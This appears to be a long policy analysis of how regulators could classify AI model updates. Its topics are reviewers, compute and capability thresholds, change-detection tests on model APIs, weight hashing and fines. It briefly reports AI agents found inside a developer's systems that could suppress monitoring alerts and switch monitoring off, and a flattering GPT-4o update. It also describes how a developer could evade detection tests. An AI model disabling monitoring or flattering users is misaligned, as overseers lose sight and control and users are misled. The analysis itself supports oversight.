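In an invented example, a reviewing firm that objects to a wrong classification has a 25% chance (*q*) of losing $20 million in future business (*V*). If it confirms the classification instead, it has a 5% chance (*e*) of being found out and losing $40 million (*L*). Objecting therefore costs the firm $5 million on average, while confirming costs it $2 million. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract. Having someone other than the developer assign the reviewer brings *q* close to zero, and repeating some of the firm's reviews raises *e*.

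Other business with the developer raises *V*. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Illinois's ban on a "financial interest" would clearly cover shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a joint business group.

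A nonprofit that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access and computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but it does mean that a company could make such an investigation much harder without formally refusing it. A reviewer therefore needs a guaranteed computing budget as well as a guaranteed salary.

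A reviewer's access also depends on whether employees are willing to talk. A reviewer who saw only GPT-4o's scores, for example, would have missed the testers' doubts. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed they had been dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. It is therefore nearly as important that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as that it provides the laptops.

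Competent reviewers are scarce. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about auditing a whole company, but confirming classifications is a much smaller job. At five days each, as in the estimate for change-log audits, 40 updates a year would take about 15% of the team's time, though the same six people have to assess everything else too. Most of the schemes also draw on the same few organisations. METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ziosi and her co-writers conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

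An annual audit is too slow to confirm a classification before release, and a reviewer called in only for the final version must either rush or delay the launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version also miss dangers that arise during development, and that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound for updates. A reviewer who has followed an update from its first training run already knows about any new reward signal and the testers' doubts, and so can reach a decision in days.

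Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for two years may come to see them as colleagues and accept their assumptions. Rotating the evaluators would help, but the review would lose some knowledge each time. A regulator could also have a reviewer who has never worked at the company repeat a sample of the decisions.

### The power to overrule a developer

A reviewer that can only publish has some influence, especially over a company that cares about its reputation. It can't stop an update that will do its harm in the first week. To overrule a classification, it would need the following powers and protections:

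1. **Full sight of updates.** The developer shows the reviewer every entry in its change log before release. The reviewer gets the access to models, test outputs and staff that a change-log inspector would need.
2. **A binding decision.** If the reviewer decides that an update needs a reassessment, the developer may not release it until it has done one or a regulator has overturned the decision.
3. **A deadline.** The reviewer has perhaps five working days for an ordinary update and longer for one that adds tools, loosens safeguards or uses a new training method. An ordinary update may go ahead if the reviewer misses the deadline, but one of the riskier kind may not.
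4. **Security of tenure.** The regulator assigns the reviewer for a fixed term, pays it from a levy on all frontier developers, and alone can remove it, for stated reasons.
5. **A direct line to the regulator.** The reviewer can send its unredacted findings to the regulator without the developer's permission.

The emergency exception to advance notification should apply here too, so that urgent rollbacks don't have to wait. The developer also needs a quick way to appeal, because a secure reviewer may be too cautious. The public will blame it for letting a dangerous update through but not for delaying a useful one. If the regulator published how often it overturned each reviewer's decisions, the figures would reveal habitual over-classification as well as habitual leniency.

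The reviewer would also have to decide what the developer's own rules mean. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to argue for its reading of the ambiguous rule before the release. It might well have won, but the reviewer would have made the decision. Likewise, a European developer should have to persuade the reviewer that its model is "similarly safe or safer" before it can be exempt from external evaluation.

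## Can a published compute or capability threshold settle the classification?

A reviewer who can overrule a developer needs a standard to apply, and a phrase like "substantially modified" is open to dispute. A published number should reduce the disagreement. If every update above a certain figure needed a reassessment, the developer, the reviewer and the public could reach the same answer from the same measurement. Anthropic used a rule of this kind until early 2026, and the European Commission has a numerical test for companies that modify other companies' models. The difficulty in both cases is deciding what to measure and who measures it.

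### Effective compute and the fourfold trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. If *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency (how much each operation achieves), the increase from an old model to a new one is

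K = (C_new / C_old) × (A_new / A_old)

If a developer doubles its training compute and also adopts a method that needs half as many operations for the same performance, each factor is 2, so *K* is 4. Counting only operations would show a doubling. Anthropic still reasons this way in its current policy, where a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

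Efficiency is hard to observe directly, so Anthropic defined the increase by its result in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025). An increase of *K* meant that a model had improved on relevant tasks as much as if the company had trained the baseline model with *K* times the compute. To use this definition, a developer needs to know how scores rise with compute. If each doubling adds 3 points to a test, and the new model gains *g* points, then

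K = 2^(g/3)

A gain of 6 points gives a *K* of 4, while a gain of 5 points gives about 3.2. With an error of one point either way, the 5-point gain could mean a *K* anywhere from 2.5 to 4. The 3-point figure is invented, but any measure of this kind turns small errors in a score into large errors in *K*.

Anthropic's fourfold trigger for Claude Opus 4.1 was a *K* of 4 on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, relative to the last model that had a comprehensive assessment. The six-month test could also trigger an assessment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order one.

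The comparison with the last assessed model was useful because it captured cumulative gains. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together multiply it by about 4.1 and trigger an assessment, though none would come close alone.

The fourfold test was less suited to routine updates. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first phase of training, but most updates to a deployed model come later. The company had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques, so it used elapsed time instead. Claude Opus 4.1 came out about three months after Opus 4, too soon for the six-month test, so only the fourfold test applied. In the compliance statement published with the model, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had not met this test but gave no figure for effective compute that outsiders could compare with the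 threshold.

### Why the number went

Anthropic had already loosened the calendar test once, in October 2024, when it extended the interval between evaluations from the three months set in the first version of its policy to six. It explained that the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and should have committed to one at least every six months. A fixed deadline would have been easier to enforce because outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic met it.

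Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the fourfold trigger with periodic Risk Reports. Under the July version, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed by a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no figure for "significantly".

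Like the old six-month test, a fixed schedule eventually covers small updates that nobody thought important, but it can be slow. If Anthropic released an update the day after a report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later and took the full six months to publish the next one, no Risk Report would cover the update for about seven months. A system card might cover it sooner.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was that one company can't keep the overall risk from AI low if its competitors don't take similar precautions, so the rewrite doesn't prove that the fourfold trigger had failed. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work, says that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". The old policy had also warned that effective compute was a fairly new concept that the company might replace.

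In recent system cards, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic no longer uses a numerical threshold for these comparisons, but it still ran evaluations on both models before reaching these conclusions.

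Comparing an update only with the company's best model can miss a gain that matters. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. If a developer offers its strongest model only to vetted users and then gives everyone an upgraded second-best one, the public can do more than before even though the strongest model hasn't changed.

The current policy also provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could have recalculated *K* from the test results under the old rule. The reviewer can now check that someone judged whether a model was "significantly more capable", but the new rule gives no figure to compare that judgement with.

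### Europe's one-third criterion

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, contain a test based on compute alone. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the most advanced models, that is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

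This is a high bar. To modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and meet it, a developer would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations, enough to make a model a frontier model in California. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be in scope.

The test does not apply to the original developer's own updates. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes any later training by the same developer, before or after release. A developer could therefore use half the original compute on further training without the Commission treating the result as a new model. The developer must still assess and reduce risk throughout the model's life, and the Code of Practice determines when it must reassess.

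The distinction makes sense for the Commission's purpose of deciding who is responsible for a model. An outside modifier may have no duties until it becomes a provider, whereas the original developer already has them. But this means that Europe's clearest numerical threshold for modified models doesn't help to classify a developer's own updates. A regulator using it for that purpose would have to add up all the training since the last full assessment. Otherwise, four updates of 10% each would fall below the limit individually but exceed it together.

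California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed figure instead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the bill's final text would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That number of operations is a tenth of the original compute for the model in the example above. A fixed figure is easier to apply because a modifier needs no information about the original training run, but it becomes a smaller share of training compute as models grow.

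### What compute can miss

Compute appeals to regulators because developers can measure it, outsiders can verify it, and both can estimate it before training begins. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. A developer that knows the threshold has a reason to look for improvements that use less compute.

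Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more of its effort into post-training, which had begun to give better returns. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute figures, so Epoch's conclusion is an estimate. If it is right, a rule based on raw compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 and allowed OpenAI to release it using evidence gathered for the older model. Nobody proposed treating GPT-5, a new flagship, as a minor update, but developers can use the same techniques for updates.

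An update can improve a model substantially while using little compute. Williams and colleagues describe research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning, prompting and giving it tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. By that measure, an update could pass Anthropic's old fourfold threshold while using a thirtieth of the compute that the Commission's criterion allows. The gains were measured on particular benchmarks and on models from 2023 or earlier, so the exact multiples may not hold for today's models.

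A limit on training compute misses changes that involve no training, such as giving a model a command line, letting it reason for ten times longer or removing a filter. The limit might still be worth having, because it forces a reassessment after a very large training run even if nobody has noticed a new ability. But it can't show that an update below the limit is minor.

### Measuring the change directly

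The alternative is to test the updated model alongside its reference version and measure the difference in capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues set out two approaches for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. One measures the change in behaviour itself, and the other predicts it from facts about the modification. Deciding when a modified model needs reassessment is a slightly different question, but the measurements would be similar.

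Testers can measure an update directly by comparing the old and new models' capability profiles or their individual answers. To build a profile, a tester gives the model questions of increasing difficulty and estimates the difficulty it can handle in each of several broad areas. The distance between two profiles can be the sum of the absolute changes or only the largest single change. If one update raises four capabilities by 1.5 points each and another raises a single capability by 6 points, the sum is 6 for both, but the largest change is 1.5 for the first and 6 for the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it tracks successive changes in the same direction. For dangerous capabilities, the largest change seems at least as important, since an attacker may need only one capability.

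Comparing individual answers picks up changes that a profile can hide. One measure, called CAPA, calculates how often two models choose the same option in a multiple-choice test, allowing for the agreement that would arise by chance between two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but a simpler one counts only the final answers. Imagine a test with four options per question, on which the old and new models each get 80% right and give the same answer 90% of the time. Chance agreement is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both make the same mistake:

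0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.65

CAPA is therefore (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. Overall accuracy hasn't changed, and the two profiles could be identical, but one answer in ten is different. If the newly correct answers were about growing a pathogen and the newly wrong ones were about history, the update would have made the model more dangerous.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark. That is reasonable for deciding whether a general-purpose model is a new model. To decide whether an update needs a reassessment, a regulator would also want to compare individual answers, at least in the areas it worries about most. Answers can change without the model becoming more dangerous, so a low CAPA score is better treated as a reason to read the changed answers than as a verdict.

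### Predicting the change from the modification

Testing takes time, so the study also considers quicker indicators: the cost of the modification, the compute and data it used, the variety of the data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights that changed. Only strength applies to every type of modification in the study, and a tester would have to measure it differently for each type. The study treats cost, compute and data as inapplicable to quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision. Even among fine-tuning methods, some achieve much more than others with the same compute. It also matters whether a modification adds or removes a skill, because adding one is much harder.

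Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to find out which indicators predict how much a modification changes a model's profile. A researcher would apply one type of modification at different strengths to a range of models and measure how much each model's profile changed. To study quantisation, for instance, the researcher might store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and compare each version with its original. If an indicator predicted the change well enough, a regulator could set a limit on that indicator.

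Such experiments could justify light treatment for some common modifications. They would have to include unusual training data, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can sometimes change a model's behaviour broadly, as the insecure-code experiments showed. They would also need repeating as training methods changed. Until someone runs such experiments, a limit such as "1% of training compute" is only a guess about how much behaviour will change.

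### Three ways to get the difference wrong

Even a direct comparison depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers who do it badly will underestimate the model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded "significant under-elicitation" but argued that the models were far enough below the danger thresholds for it not to matter.

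Weak elicitation matters more when a small difference decides the classification. Suppose a reference version scored 60 on a cyber test after careful elicitation, and an updated model could score 66 with the same care but scores only 61 in a hurried test. The measured gain is 1 point instead of 6. A fair comparison would use the same prompts, tools and computing budget for both models, and the reviewer should be able to repeat it.

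A fair comparison can also mislead. If testers find a better prompting method and apply it to both models, the reference version's score might rise from 60 to 66 and the update might score 67. The difference is again 1 point, and this time it is accurate, but both models now score well above the 60 on which the developer based its safety case. A small difference shows that the update is about as dangerous as the reference version, but it doesn't show that either is safe. A regulator should therefore compare the update's score with both the original and new scores of the reference version.

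The choice of benchmarks, and the weight given to each, can hide or exaggerate a change. A model that already scores 97% on a test can gain at most 3 more points, however much it improves. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mixture of tests in areas such as coding and science. If an update gained 8 points in coding and 2 in biology, the average would be 5 points with equal weights but 6.2 with a 70% weight on coding. By the formula used earlier, *K* would be about 3.2 with equal weights and 4.2 with the heavier coding weight, so whether the update crossed the threshold would depend on the weights alone. The developer should have to fix the weights before it sees the results. Setting a separate limit for each dangerous capability would avoid the averaging.

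### How small changes add up

Random error is the third source of trouble, and its effect is easiest to see over several releases. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table applies it to four OpenAI models:

| Model | Index score | Gain over the previous model listed | Gain over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
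| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 8.6 |

Suppose a hypothetical rule requires a reassessment after a gain of 5 points. If the developer compares each model with the one before, none of the three later models triggers a reassessment, even though the last is 8.6 points above the first. If it compares each with GPT-5 as a fixed reference version, GPT-5.4 triggers one with a gain of 6.2. Once GPT-5.4 has been reassessed, it becomes the new reference version, and GPT-5.5, only 2.4 points higher, can rely on GPT-5.4's evidence. This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not describe how OpenAI classified these models.

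The fixed reference version solves the problem of small steps, but the result still depends on how the rule treats error. Assume that each score has a margin of 2 points either way. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is larger:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

GPT-5.2's gain of 3.8 points could then be as high as 6.6, so it would trigger a cautious rule that required a reassessment whenever the true gain might exceed 5 points. A rule that ignored error would first require a reassessment for GPT-5.4. A lenient rule that required one only when the gain almost certainly exceeded 5 points would first apply to GPT-5.5, whose gain is at least 5.8. The first reassessment could therefore come at any of the three releases under the same scores and threshold, so a regulator that publishes a threshold also needs to publish how it treats error.

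The level of the trigger is a policy choice. If it were 3 points instead of 5, and ignoring error, GPT-5.2 would need a reassessment and so would GPT-5.5, which is 4.8 points higher, so the work would double. Pacchiardi and colleagues declined to propose a threshold, partly because the choice should draw on data about how many modified models each threshold would catch. A regulator could get this data by asking developers to report deltas for a year before attaching consequences to them.

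A general index would also be a poor trigger on its own. A model could gain 2 points overall while improving greatly at one kind of attack, or gain 6 points from better mathematics with little effect on any danger the regulator cares about.

### A reason to reassess, not a reason to skip

These weaknesses matter less if a threshold can trigger a reassessment but never rule one out. Any update that crosses it is reassessed, with no argument about whether the change is "material". The developer still has to explain why the existing evidence holds for an update that stays below it. The flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have stayed below any sensible compute or capability threshold, so it would have been approved automatically under a rule that treated all such updates as minor.

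Williams and colleagues propose that rules for companies that modify other developers' models combine specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, with a general one, such as having reason to believe that the modification raises risk to an unacceptable level. Specific criteria give more certainty than general ones and leave less room for dispute, but they go out of date sooner. For a developer's own updates, the specific criteria might be a cumulative compute limit, a score limit for each dangerous capability and a list of changes that always count, such as giving the model command-line access. A harmless update will occasionally meet one of these criteria and be over-classified.

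Someone also has to keep the threshold figures current. A legislature can define the category in broad terms and let an agency set and update the figures. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this arrangement as common in American law. The figures should not be left to company policies, because Zhu found that developers often revise their policies without fully announcing what has changed.

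### When firms apply public criteria themselves

Publishing the criteria doesn't settle who applies them. American medical-device makers have worked with public criteria for decades, and they decide for themselves whether a change to a device requires a new 510(k), the application that claims substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. They must file one if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

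The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) turns that phrase into flowcharts. The manufacturer answers yes-or-no questions about labels, materials, design and performance, such as whether the change affects cleaning or sterilisation, whether a risk assessment finds new or significantly altered risks, and whether tests produce unexpected results. Depending on the answers, the manufacturer either submits a new application or puts a note in its own files. The FDA may not see that note unless it inspects the company.

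The guidance handles small changes as the index example suggests. A manufacturer should compare the modified device with the version in its most recent 510(k), not the immediately preceding version, and consider the combined effect of every change since that filing. It should also reconsider a decision not to file if routine testing produces unexpected results. An AI regulator could adopt both rules almost word for word.

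The flowcharts make a decision easier to check afterwards because an inspector can see which question the manufacturer answered wrongly. But most of the questions still require judgement, and the manufacturer has a stake in the answers. The pre-2017 edition also used flowcharts, and it did not prevent one of the system's best-known failures.

### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to examine and treat the ducts of the liver and pancreas. A small lever at its tip, the elevator, guides instruments into place, and a wire in a narrow channel moves the lever. In older models that channel was open, and hospital staff had to clean it between patients. In 2010 Olympus, the largest maker, began selling the TJF-Q180V in the United States with a sealed channel meant to keep fluids out. The company decided the change did not require a new 510(k).

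The seal did not always work, and bacteria could survive around the intricate tip even after hospital staff had followed the cleaning instructions. *Preventable Tragedies*, a January 2016 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate health committee, linked duodenoscopes with closed channels, including the Olympus model, to at least 25 outbreaks of antibiotic-resistant infection between 2012 and early 2015. The outbreaks affected at least 250 patients worldwide. After an outbreak at a Dutch hospital in 2012, an independent expert had warned that the Olympus design could trap bacteria, but Olympus did not alert American hospitals broadly until 2015.

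Around the beginning of 2014, about three years after sales began, the FDA learned that the device lacked its own clearance and told Olympus to apply, which it did that October. The agency let hospitals keep using the device in the meantime because doctors performed more than 500,000 procedures a year with duodenoscopes and had few alternatives. In January 2016 the FDA cleared a version with a tighter seal, and Olympus agreed to recall and repair about 4,400 devices. Once hospitals relied on the original, the FDA had little practical choice about whether to allow it, which is a good argument for resolving a doubtful classification before an update spreads.

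An application in 2010 might not have prevented the infections. The Senate staff found that manufacturers lacked adequate evidence that hospitals could reliably clean these devices in practice, and an FDA reviewer at the time might have accepted the same laboratory tests that Olympus relied on. The problem also continued after clearance. In 2019 the FDA reported that up to 5.4% of properly collected samples from duodenoscopes that hospitals had cleaned still tested positive for dangerous bacteria. But Olympus's decision removed the chance for someone outside the company to ask for better evidence before doctors used the device on patients.

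Olympus's change looked like a safety improvement, and an AI developer could make the same mistake with a new filter or a new way of training a model to refuse. Under the 2017 flowcharts, a redesign that changed what hospitals had to clean should at least have prompted the question about cleaning. A numerical threshold would have helped only if it had been based on a relevant quantity, such as the bacteria left after ordinary hospital staff had cleaned the device, and someone other than Olympus had measured it.

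## How would a hidden misclassification come to light, and what should follow?

Log audits and advance notices both let an outsider check only what the developer has written down. If an update is never logged, no audit sample will contain it.

Developers can also leave changes out of the log by accident. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three occasions in 2025 when Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, which its developer, xAI, blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. AI agents could also interfere with a developer's records. According to the Associated Press, California says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company found agents inside its own systems that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log.

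### Watching for changes from outside

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes to those models. All nine label their versions and seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for a customer to confirm that the model answering a request is the one that was evaluated for safety. Only two list which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. Six also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or some competitive uses, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest. One person scored the companies, though a co-author checked the evidence.

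Outsiders can also look for changes in a model's answers. The test in Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compares two sets of answers collected through an API, the interface that customers' software uses:

D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token (a word or part of one). If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so *D* is close to zero.

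With 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as watermarks and weights stored at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed, which is a declared conflict of interest. A regulator would have no published weights to compare with for a closed model, so it would have to save a set of answers at the time of the full assessment and compare later answers with those.

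Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 2.6 a year for each unchanged model. If the regulator repeated the test after every alarm and acted only when the second result was also positive, it would act on a false alarm about once every eight years per unchanged model. The chance of catching a typical alteration in a given week would also fall, from 77% to 60%, but if the change lasted, the next week's test could still catch it.

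Cheaper methods make hourly checks possible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens. When they compared a changed model with an unchanged one, their test scored the changed model higher about 91.5% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 services. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's API, but the study didn't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. No provider confirmed a change, and two replied that they could not share details.

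Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. At its least random setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost tied and the first token varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method did almost as well as the one based on probabilities. It found lasting changes in 8 of 53 low-priced services over 23 days, and one of these matched a public notice that Together AI had replaced a model. The method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does with its main reasoning models.

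A regulator may not want an alarm for every tiny change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that lets the tester choose how much change to tolerate in a particular behaviour. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets repeatedly that the model has changed by more than the tolerance. If it hasn't, there is at most a 5% chance that the $1 will ever grow to $20, so the tester can raise the alarm at $20 without fixing the number of questions in advance.

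To try this out, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models and scored their answers for toxicity, with the tolerance set at zero. For a Llama model, the test caught even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. False alarms stayed below 5%. However, the test needs a reliable way to score each behaviour, and it can miss an isolated change, such as a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase.

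These tests can show that something has changed, but not that the developer misclassified an update. The cause may be new chips or serving software. Those changes can affect users too. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Anthropic's models for weeks before the company found them. The auditor should then compare the date of the alarm with the change log and ask the developer to explain any change the log doesn't list.

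A dishonest developer could recognise the test questions and send them to the old model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study of such evasion, found that the test by Gao and colleagues had less than a 20% chance of detecting lower-precision versions of smaller models. Differences in serving software can also cause false results, according to the same study. To make this evasion harder, a regulator should send its questions from ordinary customer accounts and keep changing them. Some questions should be close to the limits of the model's safeguards, because a relaxed filter on biology questions may not affect the response to a prompt like "x".

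### Fingerprinting the weights

If the developer cooperates, a regulator can check the weights themselves. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. A cryptographic commitment works in a similar way. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a commitment reveals nothing about the information it covers, but the developer can't later substitute something else. A developer could give the regulator a commitment to the weights at the full assessment and another at each release, and an inspector could later check whether the stored files match.

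The log of these commitments also needs protection against editing. *Atlas* (2025) uses a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left. If the regulator keeps that final hash, it can tell whether anyone has since altered an entry. The developer could protect its written reasons for each classification the same way. It could keep them confidential until an audit, but could not rewrite them undetected after something went wrong.

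Matching hashes prove only that two files are identical, so the developer could store the assessed file and run another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that knowing which model is running doesn't make the model trustworthy. A hash of the weights also doesn't detect changes to the system prompt, tools, inference compute or safeguards, and a harmless change of file format produces a new hash.

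*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a broader fingerprint that combines the weights, the filtering and sampling rules, the serving code and the time, all measured by secure hardware while the model runs. A regulator checking updates would also want it to include the system prompt and the list of tools. Chips could also record snapshots of the weights they are using, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated would take one to five years to become feasible. Mathematical proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to make proof-based audits practical without revealing the provider's model. In the meantime, an inspector could arrive unannounced and hash the weights on a few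 of the developer's servers.

### Incidents and insiders

Some misclassifications will come to light only when something goes wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that causes injury or death, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

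These reports would miss many misclassifications. A developer would not have to report an update that makes a model much better at cyberattacks until one of these incidents occurs, and the update that made GPT-4o flattering would probably not have counted as an incident. An incident report would be more useful if the developer had to list every update since the last full assessment and how it had classified each one.

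An employee can report a misclassification earlier, perhaps before release. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue if developers do. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who retrains the model for style may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Contractors have less protection, which is a problem if they do the testing.

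The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people with professional ties to a developer, including contractors. They can track a report and answer questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Act extends the EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act.

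Companies that build products on a model are well placed to notice a silent update, because it may break their products. They can complain about the model's developer through a channel separate from the AI Office's public complaints tool. Ordinary users can't use that tool to report breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

### When does honest classification pay?

Detection deters a developer only if the likely penalty outweighs the gain. Let *q* be the chance that a regulator detects and punishes a deliberate under-classification, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the developer gains by avoiding a reassessment. Honest classification pays when

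q × F > G

In the earlier example, an audit that samples 25 of 475 log entries has a 24% chance of finding at least one of the 5 wrong ones. With that chance of detection, a $1 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of $240,000, which a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about every six minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, for an expected penalty of $144 million.

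The table compares these fines with three possible gains, using invented costs of delay. It assumes that a reassessment costs $2 million. It also counts lost revenue as lost profit, which overstates the gain somewhat.

| What the developer avoids | Gain | Detection chance needed with a $1 million fine | Detection chance needed with a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reassessment with no delay | $2 million | No chance is high enough | 0.3% |
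| A reassessment and a two-week delay that costs 1% of revenue in that time | $9.7 million | No chance is high enough | 1.6% |
| A reassessment and a six-week delay that costs 10% of revenue in that time | $232 million | No chance is high enough | 39% |

The $1 million fine is too small even if the regulator catches every offence. The $600 million fine deters cheating in the first two cases, but a 24% chance of detection is too low in the third. A developer in a close race to release an important update might therefore still gain by cheating.

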